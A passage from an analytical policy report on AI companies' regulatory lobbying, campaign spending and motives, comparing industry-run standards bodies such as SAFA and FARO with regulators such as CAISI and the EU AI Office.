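The letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems expect rapid acceleration and fear it. Its 1,300 signatures do not show support for the companies' proposals, because the letter does not mention release rules, open weights or a standards body. The signatures are also not fully independent. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and senior executives signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, so employees of those companies risked little by signing. The signatures from Meta may carry more weight, because its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed even though Mark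 Zuckerberg opposes rules that could delay a release.

Critics reply that AI employees usually receive part of their pay in shares, so they have a stake too. That is a reason to discount their testimony, but a weaker one than if their financial interest clearly favoured slower development. Slower development could protect a leading company's position, but it would also delay the products that are supposed to justify its share price. The high rate of signing at Anthropic could reflect a financial motive, but it could equally reflect worried people choosing to work there.

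Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, criticised the letter for "softpedaling". He compared it to bridge engineers praising a better commute while experts argue about whether the bridge will collapse. The letter's wording was surprisingly mild if it was meant to frighten the public into accepting new rules.

### Warnings before a stock listing

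The timing of the September warnings looks suspicious. Amodei published his essay about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and investors expected OpenAI to go public too. According to ABC News, the companies took the chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market at the time, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

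Amodei's answer to Karpf is that a careful company sets a better example when it leads the field, and leading takes money. But this argument could justify almost any profitable decision.

An approaching share sale may have made the companies keener to speak, but other events also explain the timing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman said had forced the company to pause training. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in a widely read post that called for a halt to protect people from "superhuman" systems.

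The warnings also created problems for AI companies. Erickson cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing would list public backlash against AI as a risk to the business. By late October, many politicians in Washington regarded AI leaders as a "monumental political liability", according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). These problems are weak evidence that the warnings were sincere, because a lobbying strategy can also backfire.

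Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Erickson adds that The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's post, and that the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to heads of groups that received money from a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. The early story shows that Coxon or someone else talked to a reporter in advance, as people who plan a public resignation often do, but not that Anthropic arranged the resignation. Coxon also wanted a pause, which Amodei rejects as "both infeasible and undesirable".

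The overlap between investors and funders deserves more attention. If the same people own part of Anthropic and pay for the groups that advise on regulation, those groups are less independent than they appear. But the overlap could also have begun with concern about AI risk. Tallinn was funding work on that risk well before Anthropic existed, and someone with that concern might well invest in a company that promised to be careful. They would then have a financial interest as well.

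### The accusers' interests

Gomez's argument would be good for Cohere's business. The company installs its models on systems that its customers control, and sells them to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. In June he warned that renting AI from foreign providers was a security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Customers who distrust the American laboratories are more likely to buy from him. However, his views on regulation have not simply followed Cohere's commercial interests. Soon after the company made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, he told Axios (2023) that he welcomed early government interest in the technology.

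Some of his factual claims are better supported than others. Amodei did ask for government help with coordination between competitors, so the request to adjust competition rules is real. The claim that a few companies would dictate terms to the whole world goes beyond the evidence, because SAFA's planners had not decided its membership or powers.

Meta and Nvidia both have a commercial interest in open models, and a slowdown would also hurt Nvidia's chip sales. Axios' *What they're saying* (2023) listed Nvidia among the investors in Cohere, one of the accusers. Sacks is a venture capitalist, a profession that makes its money from the startups he wants to protect. The administration he advises has political reasons to play down the danger, because AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth.

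The closed developers do have more revenue to defend. Research by MIT and Georgia Tech, cited in a Brookings article, found that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Closed models therefore earn about six times as much per unit of usage as open models. Their developers have few sales left to take from open competitors, and would gain mainly by protecting their high prices. The revenue figures understate what companies on the open side, such as Nvidia and Meta, have at stake, because these companies make their money from chips and advertising.

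Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's shares should be just as ready to dismiss Zuckerberg's or Gomez's reassurances. Critics who sell no models, such as Karpf and Timothy Noah (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026), are the hardest to dismiss on these grounds. Both want AI regulation but don't want Anthropic or OpenAI to write it.

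## Does the companies' lobbying fit the charge?

The companies' lobbying mostly fits the charge that they want weak rules, and fits less well the charge that they want strict rules to shut out rivals. Anthropic is the main exception. In 2024 it asked California to soften a safety bill, but by 2026 it was spending tens of millions of dollars to support regulation. It could be doing so to keep rivals out or because it fears the technology.

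### What each motive predicts

We would expect a company to lobby for strict rules if it wants to keep competitors out, and for loose rules if it wants to avoid constraint. A company that sincerely fears its own products should accept strict rules even when they burden it more than they burden its rivals.

| Proposal | Company seeking a barrier | Company avoiding constraint | Company with a sincere fear |
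|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule for large and small developers | Supports | Opposes | Supports if it reduces the danger |
| Strict rule for the largest developers only | Opposes, unless it hits an important rival | Opposes | Supports |
| Duty to publish what it already publishes | Supports if rivals do not yet comply | Accepts, to head off something stricter | Supports, but asks for more |
| Federal ban on state rules with nothing in their place | Opposes | Supports | Opposes |

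The best test of a company's motives is whether it supports a strict rule that spares small developers, because usually only a sincere company has a reason to. Most of the American laws that have passed are disclosure laws, which all three kinds of company can accept, so a company's support for them reveals little.

### Anthropic

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to a strict rule that applied only to the richest developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety protocol, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut down any model still under their control. The state attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

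In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a planned state agency and limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Amodei argued that the science of testing AI was still new, which was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" (quoted in Yew and Judge, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, 2025). Legislators made many of the changes. In August, he told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

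Anthropic requested changes that a company trying to avoid constraint would want. But it then mildly supported the bill while its largest competitors opposed it, and a company that only wanted to avoid constraint would have opposed it too. Anthropic's support could also have been meant to create a barrier for competitors, because the bill would have made it riskier for Meta to publish the weights of its largest models.

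Anthropic supported regulation more firmly in 2025. In June, Amodei wrote in The New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July. In September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law. Its opposition to the ban is consistent with a sincere fear of AI's risks or a wish for rules that keep competitors out, but a company trying to avoid regulation would have wanted the ban.

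Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence because the company already published most of what the law requires. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which saves them further spending and forces competitors to meet the same standard. SB 53 could force a large competitor with poor safety practices to do so, though its revenue threshold protects small ones.

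Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to make that complaint, but companies often make it about bills they simply dislike. Anthropic welcomed the revised version that the governor signed in December.

By 2026 Anthropic wanted a federal agency to have the kind of power it had asked California to give up two years earlier. Models had become much more dangerous by then, which would explain the change if the company is sincere. But Anthropic had also grown from a challenger into a market leader, and market leaders benefit more from barriers to entry than challengers do.

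Anthropic's confidential draft bill, rare evidence of its private lobbying, was narrower than its public framework. Anthropic may have wanted a bill that a Republican Congress would pass, since Amodei asked for more after the Democrats won the midterm elections. But supporting strict rules in public while offering legislators milder ones in private also fits the safety advocates' version of the charge.

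### OpenAI

OpenAI's positions in Europe and California fit a wish to avoid constraint. In 2022, while the EU AI Act was in draft, it told European officials in a document that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. A high-risk label would have brought much heavier duties. By the time TIME published the document in 2023, Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing. Wei and colleagues cite TIME's reporting as evidence that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

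OpenAI's written advice to the US government in 2023 was also milder than Altman's testimony. Yew and Judge quote its response to a request for comment, in which the company called methods for evaluating risk and capability "nascent" and asked the government to help them mature. An agency could issue licences while the tests improved, so the two positions are compatible. But a company that wanted licensing as a barrier to competitors would have little reason to stress how immature the tests were.

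In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models and that the bill would slow innovation in California. OpenAI could easily have paid for the audits the bill required. If it had wanted costly rules to keep competitors out of frontier development, supporting the bill would have been a good way to get them.

OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. That summer, in a similar proposal about SB 53, it suggested that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This would have spared OpenAI some duplicate paperwork, but also let voluntary commitments take the place of a state law.

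By December 2025 OpenAI was expressing support for the RAISE Act, though it still wanted a federal law. Its 2026 policy agenda asks every state to require incident reports and independent audits. The audits would go further than SB 53, which is evidence that OpenAI is not simply trying to avoid constraint. However, people close to the company have paid for a campaign with the opposite aim. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes election groups, backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

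### Google and Meta

Google sought exemptions from the EU AI Act in its response to the 2021 draft. It argued that companies should prioritise technologies that protect privacy, and that these would make it hard to comply with the Act's requirements on datasets or to give regulators direct access to the data. Yew and Judge treat this as an example of a protective technology that also helps a company avoid regulation. The conflict is real, because a regulator cannot easily inspect data that nobody can read, but Google proposed to resolve it by reducing inspection.

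Google also asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the Act because it was "critically important to AI innovation". The final Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. A company that wanted to suppress open competitors would not have asked for this, but Google made the request before ChatGPT existed, when openly available models posed little threat to its business.

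Google objected to SB 1047 in 2024 and asked the White House in 2025 for a federal law that would override state laws. It proposed FARO, an industry-funded regulator, after several years of mostly resisting binding rules. That history makes FARO look more like an attempt to prevent stronger regulation than part of a long campaign for a barrier.

Meta has been the most consistent opponent of binding rules. It objected to SB 1047 partly because it thought the bill would discourage open releases. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it.

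Signing the code did not necessarily place much of a burden on those four signatories. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an account in which the code became weaker at each stage of drafting, until its protections for human rights were optional. Industry took part in the drafting, but this alone does not prove that it caused the changes.

We can learn little from Meta's opposition about whether release rules are a barrier. A company that publishes weights would oppose a rule against publishing them whether the rule protected the public or only the company's competitors.

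### The veto of SB 1047

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, blames industry pressure and argues that companies disliked the prospect of liability most of all. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also stresses how hard much of the industry fought such a narrow bill.

Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Some academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, critics would need to show that the companies' pressure plausibly changed his decision. The companies clearly wanted the veto, but nobody has shown that he would have signed the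 bill without their campaign.

### Federal lobbying

AI companies spend far more on lobbying than they did a few years ago. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts lobbying on AI at a record $130 million in 2025. According to the campaign group Issue One, six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

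The table gives spending on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, from Issue One figures that another campaign group, Tech Oversight, published.

| Company | Spending, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million |

This was a record for both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026). They broke it the next quarter, spending a combined $3.17 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Over the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. These totals come from a Financial Times report, which the Norwegian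 site Digi.no summarised in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

The largest lobbying budget still belongs to Meta, which opposes release rules. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter (Quartz, 2026), which brought its half-year total to about $13.1 million, more than twice as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

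Lobbying spending rose again that quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

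Spending totals are a poor guide to motive. Companies must disclose which bills and subjects they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Nvidia's lobbying may be about chip exports, and Meta's about child safety. Any of the three motives would also lead companies to spend more while Congress has at least 99 AI bills before it, according to a count POGO cites.

### Campaign money on both sides

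Election spending is more revealing because the groups that receive the money usually say what they want. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors, including Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had given more than $180 million to such committees and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Quartz reports that the whole industry has committed at least $265 million through super PACs.

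Leading the Future, a network that got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, campaigns against state AI rules. An opposing network, Public First, supports regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to one of Public First's groups, Public First Action, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The donations total more than 11 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

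The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it to support or oppose him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of election filings in The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

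The campaign against Bores is good evidence that some of OpenAI's backers want to avoid constraint. His law, the RAISE Act, costs OpenAI little. The donors spent millions of dollars, far more than anyone would save on paperwork by defeating him, so they were probably trying to deter other legislators from writing stricter laws. The donors' motives are not necessarily OpenAI's, and OpenAI had welcomed the act. But legislators who watched the race may have noticed the money more than the company's statement.

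Anthropic's donations are harder to interpret. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect the company of using safety to control the market. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told him that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Whether a regulation does this depends on what it requires and of whom. Groups affiliated with Anthropic put about $10 million into supporting a candidate whose best-known law spares small developers and imposes duties on Anthropic. That law is a weak barrier to competitors, so $10 million is a lot to spend if the aim was to hinder them. The spending makes more sense if Anthropic expects such legislators to pass stricter laws later, which could shut out competitors or provide real protection.

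Leading the Future became more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, while its network held about $34 million in cash. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future's network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and one watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

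Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an obvious interest in saying so. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, so many of these candidates might have lost without any AI money in their races. The results still suggest limits to what the industry's money can achieve in elections.

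### Research on the industry's influence

Wei and colleagues carried out the most direct study of what AI companies want from regulation. They interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included efforts to widen the EU AI Act's open-source exemption and to raise its computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

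Only three of the 17 interviews covered the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One thought AI developers had no reason to protect a market because they had not yet made much money. Developers have since earned large revenues, so that argument no longer holds. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

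In 15 interviews, the experts said the industry exerts influence through agenda-setting, which means steering the debate toward some problems and solutions and away from others. Wei and colleagues also counted 13 mentions of direct advocacy, 10 of influence through academics and 9 of companies controlling what information officials receive. The experts also mentioned trade associations, which generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. A company can therefore support a law in its own name while an association it helps to fund opposes it.

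These numbers measure what the experts believed. The researchers showed them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the fights over SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, which people who cite the study as proof of capture tend to leave out.

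Media reports show a similar pattern. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways companies can capture AI policy and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which is an argument for weaker rules. But the count covers only what journalists chose to report, and the categories include alleged breaches of existing privacy, copyright and labour law, which are misconduct but not necessarily capture. The researchers say they did not measure how much capture takes place.

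Yew and Judge explain how safety work can delay regulation. Companies say their evaluations are rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but they also say the science of evaluation is too young for binding law. Governments and companies then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and gives everyone a reason to wait for results.

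The argument is persuasive about OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements in 2023 and 2024. It is conceptual, however, and Yew and Judge neither try to prove what the companies intended nor claim that the safety methods are useless. Testing really was immature, so a sincere expert could have given the same advice. The theory has also fit Anthropic less well since 2026, when it began to ask for mandatory testing even though the science is far from settled.

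Metcalf (2025) is more worried about strict rules. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in AI & Society, he argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, describes the harms that captured safety rules could cause, and criticises several proposed remedies. His argument is a reason to examine a safety bill closely before passing it, but it is not evidence that any company has captured one.

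Public comments to federal agencies are one part of lobbying that outsiders can read in full. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information to find out whether businesses overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, a tactic known as information capture.

They found that businesses cite less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but 64% of their own research that they cited had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure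 is based on only 117 citations.

The study gives little support to the idea that businesses capture regulators through public comments alone. Businesses may not need to, since they can also meet officials privately. Tran and colleagues grouped frontier developers with all other businesses and did not record which policies the comments supported, so their data cannot show whether AI companies asked for stricter or weaker rules. They also cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text.

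### How well the predictions hold up

The table scores each motive by how well it predicts a company's behaviour.

| Company | Seeking a barrier | Avoiding constraint | Sincere fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partial fit: funds campaigns for regulation, but backs laws that spare small rivals | Partial fit: weakened SB 1047, and offered Congress a narrower bill than its public framework | Partial fit: opposed a ban on state rules, but has mostly backed laws that cost it little |
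| OpenAI | Poor fit: asked for licensing in 2023 but opposed SB 1047 | Good fit until late 2025, mixed since | Poor fit until its 2026 agenda |
| Google | Poor fit before FARO | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Meta | No fit | Good fit | Poor fit, unless it believes open models are safer |

The lobbying over SB 1047 is the worst fit for the barrier theory. If the leading closed developers had wanted an expensive rule that also made open releases harder, they should have campaigned for the bill. But OpenAI and Google opposed it, and Anthropic asked for a weaker version before giving it mild support. The evidence for Gomez's accusation that the American laboratories want to set terms for everyone else therefore has to come mainly from what they have proposed since June 2026.

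The safety advocates' accusation is better supported. Legislators weakened both SB 53 and RAISE, which is what a company trying to avoid constraints would want, but the changes may also have made the laws easier to pass or fairer to smaller companies.

SB 53 only partly supports Karpf's suspicion that Amodei wants to make others do what Anthropic already does, because the law requires little of small rivals.

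None of the companies has yet faced the hardest test, a strict federal bill that could pass. While Republicans have controlled Congress, a company could praise strong federal rules with little risk of having to obey them. That risk will grow when the Democrats take over in January, although a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If a company now publicly supports outside evaluators, liability and a power to block its models, while its lobbyists and trade associations work to remove those provisions, it was probably trying to avoid constraint all along.

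## How does an industry-run standards body differ from an independent regulator?

An industry-run standards body relies on its members' consent or on powers lent by a government, while an independent regulator has its own legal power to act against a company that objects. Whether a body is public or private can be a misleading guide to its power. FINRA is private but can bar a broker from the business because federal law backs its rules, whereas CAISI, a government office, cannot make a company hand over a model. A better comparison covers who runs each body, who pays for it and what it can do to a company that refuses.

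### Four bodies compared

The table covers the two proposed industry bodies and two existing public ones. SAFA's column is based on reports from late September, and FARO's on Google's white paper.

| Feature | SAFA | FARO | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | Not announced; the founders' working group drew up the candidates | Not specified | US Commerce Department | European Commission |
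| Who pays | Not announced | Industry | US taxpayers | EU budget |
| Who helps write the rules | Three companies so far | FARO's staff, federal experts and industry groups | Government staff, with outside advice | For the Code, independent experts and nearly 1,000 participants |
| What it publishes | Undecided | Final audit reports stay confidential | Some test results | Drafts of the Code, but few company safety reports |
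| Is joining optional? | Yes, without a law behind it | Unclear | Yes | The Code is optional; the AI Act is not |
| Penalties | Not set out | Not set out | None | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Who hears appeals | Not set out | Not set out | Nobody, as it issues no binding decisions | EU courts |

Many of SAFA's entries may change when its founders publish a charter. The board's make-up will matter a great deal. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks for independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. Google does not say whether independent directors would hold a majority on FARO's mixed board.

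FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry ones. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that critics still worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board gradually loses sight of public priorities despite its public majority. SAFA could have this problem from the start if its founding companies choose the independent members.

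### CAISI, a public office without legal powers

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies now grant outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A company that dislikes one set of results could therefore refuse access to its next model.

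CAISI does not need permission to test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It has also published tests of closed American models, but only with their developers' cooperation. Voluntary testing thus exposes open-weight developers to more unwelcome publicity than developers of gated models.

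More money would let CAISI run more tests, which would answer the doubts SAFA's planners have about its resources. Congress would still have to give CAISI the right to see a model or delay a release.

### How industry helped write the EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it is independent of AI companies but not of politics. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

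The Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including companies, academics, civil society groups and national governments. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025, so anyone could see which duties had changed between versions.

Model developers had better access than most other participants, including separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that civil society had fewer chances to be heard. The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops, since only the developers knew in detail what they could measure or change. But a company hoping to weaken the text would also want private access to the drafters, and critics say the Code became weaker from draft to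 draft.

The final Code says that signatories should have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. The developer chooses the evaluator. The two main exceptions to outside testing are when the developer can show that a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

Industry had less power over the Code than SAFA's founders would have over their own standards. The Commission decided whether the Code was adequate and could impose common rules under the AI Act if it wasn't. A company that refused to sign, as Meta did, still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

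### A failed safety test, step by step

Suppose a company plans to launch a closed model in 30 days. Outside testers find that the model gives useful help in making a dangerous virus, even with its safeguards on. The company thinks the testers are exaggerating and wants to launch on time.

An industry body might handle the case as follows, if it worked like the voluntary first phase of Hassabis's plan:

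1. The company has already shared the model, as it agreed to do when it joined.
2. The testers tell the company about the failure in confidence.
3. The company can improve the safeguards and ask for another test. If the model passes, it launches on time or a few weeks late, and the public may never hear of the problem.
4. If the company refuses, the body can withhold its approval. It might also expel the company or publish the result, if its rules allow this.
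5. The company can still launch. Customers and insurers may avoid the model, but no law prevents the sale.

The EU AI Office would proceed differently:

1. The company has to notify the Commission that it has a model in the systemic-risk class, and must assess and reduce the risks whether or not it has signed the Code.
2. If it has signed, it sends the office a report on the model's risks, normally by the launch date. It has also promised to launch only if the risks are acceptable, but it makes that judgement itself. The Act does not require official approval, so the company can launch.
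3. If officials doubt the report, the Commission can demand documents and test the model, either itself or through independent experts.
4. The Commission can accept a binding promise from the company to fix the problem. It can also order the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.
5. If the company disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first hear the company's side. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.
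6. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Neither body can be sure of stopping the launch on day 30. The industry body may well solve the problem sooner, because it sees the model before release and the company has less reason to hire lawyers. If the company won't cooperate, only the Commission can act, but its main remedy comes after release, which would be too late for a model with public weights.

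A licensing regulator could act earlier. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes requiring a government licence for every frontier model. Approved independent auditors would check the model against standards from a neutral technical agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Serious violations could bring civil or criminal penalties. Once a developer had submitted its audit, approval would be automatic after a set time unless the government objected, much as in US merger review. The deadline would protect developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could approve a dangerous model by missing it.

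If the tests in Hassabis's plan later became compulsory, his industry body would look much more like a regulator, and a company that failed them would need a way to appeal, which his essay does not describe.

### The case for an industry body

An industry-funded body could afford the specialists and computing power that frontier testing needs. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the necessary expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector, but are wary of letting industry pay for the standards.

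An industry body could also revise its rules faster than a legislature. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter, because models soon master the old ones. Companies would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. That would remove one source of industry influence, provided the body hired enough independent specialists to write the tests.

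Some opponents of heavy regulation see voluntary standards as a good compromise. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a step toward self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open.

According to 李, someone who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that new organisations of this kind would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create an institution to respond to public concern. SAFA's supporters could reply that a new body with its own testers and accredited auditors would do more than the forum does. A good test of that reply would be whether the new body can publicly report a founding member's failure.

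### The case for a regulator

A regulator can make a reluctant company comply, and the public can replace the politicians who oversee the regulator. That public control matters because setting safety standards takes more than technical knowledge. It also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable in return for cheaper software or faster medical research, and an engineer at an AI company has no special right to make that choice for everyone else.

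An industry body would also find it harder to win trust abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect US allies to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Google hopes other governments will recognise FARO's approval of a model, so the allies' reluctance could reduce the plan's commercial value as well as its legitimacy.

But a regulator can also fail. Companies can capture it even though taxpayers pay its staff. Legislators can cut its budget, and a new government can change its priorities.

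Governments can abuse their power, too. Beier and MacCarthy criticise the US administration for using export controls in June as a "kill switch" over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They object that officials acted through opaque letters instead of clear statutory rules, and they want Congress to hold export controls to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation. Google donates to the Brookings Institution, which published their article. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge decide whether to block a model, which would limit this kind of abuse but slow the response to a real danger.

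### Licensed private regulators

Several scholars have proposed combining the two models. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these competing firms. The government would audit the regulators and judge them by their results.

For example, a government might set a limit on the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system approves. A private regulator could build software that samples the bank's transactions and checks them for fraud. The regulator would profit from finding a cheaper or more accurate method, while elected officials would still decide how much fraud was acceptable. One regulator could also hold licences in several countries and adapt its service to each country's requirements.

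Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate AI companies. But he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed. They do not think it would work in all circumstances.

Hadfield and Clark would require every developer to choose a regulator, whereas Ball would make certification voluntary and give certified developers protection from some lawsuits. In *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) suggest a related arrangement in which a public-private partnership would set the standards and a market of private firms would carry out the audits.

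The main objection to these plans is that companies will shop for the most lenient regulator. A strict regulator loses customers, so competition could lower standards along with prices. In Ball's system, people harmed by a certifier's leniency would also lose some of their right to sue. Ball recognises the risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. One safeguard is that the government can withdraw a lenient certifier's authorisation, but it has to notice the leniency first.

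A government can judge private regulators by outcomes when the harm is bank fraud, which happens often enough to count, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1% under a strict private regulator and 2% under a lenient one. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is about 95% under the strict regulator (0.99⁵) and 90% under the lenient one (0.98⁵). Both would probably have a perfect record, even though one allows twice as much risk. The government would therefore have to check the quality of their work directly, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

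### Why it matters who pays the auditor

An auditor has the same problem as a private regulator if the company it checks can replace it. Let *c* be the chance that an honest bad report will cost the auditor its client, and *F* the value of the client's future fees. Let *r* be the chance that someone will discover a false good report, and *L* what the auditor would then lose. Considering only money, the auditor does better by being honest if

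r × L > c × F.

Suppose an auditor's future fees from a client are worth $10 million, and an unfavourable report has a 50% chance of losing that client. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make honesty pay. If someone other than the client assigns auditors, an unfavourable report does not lose the client, so *c* is zero and even a small penalty favours honesty.

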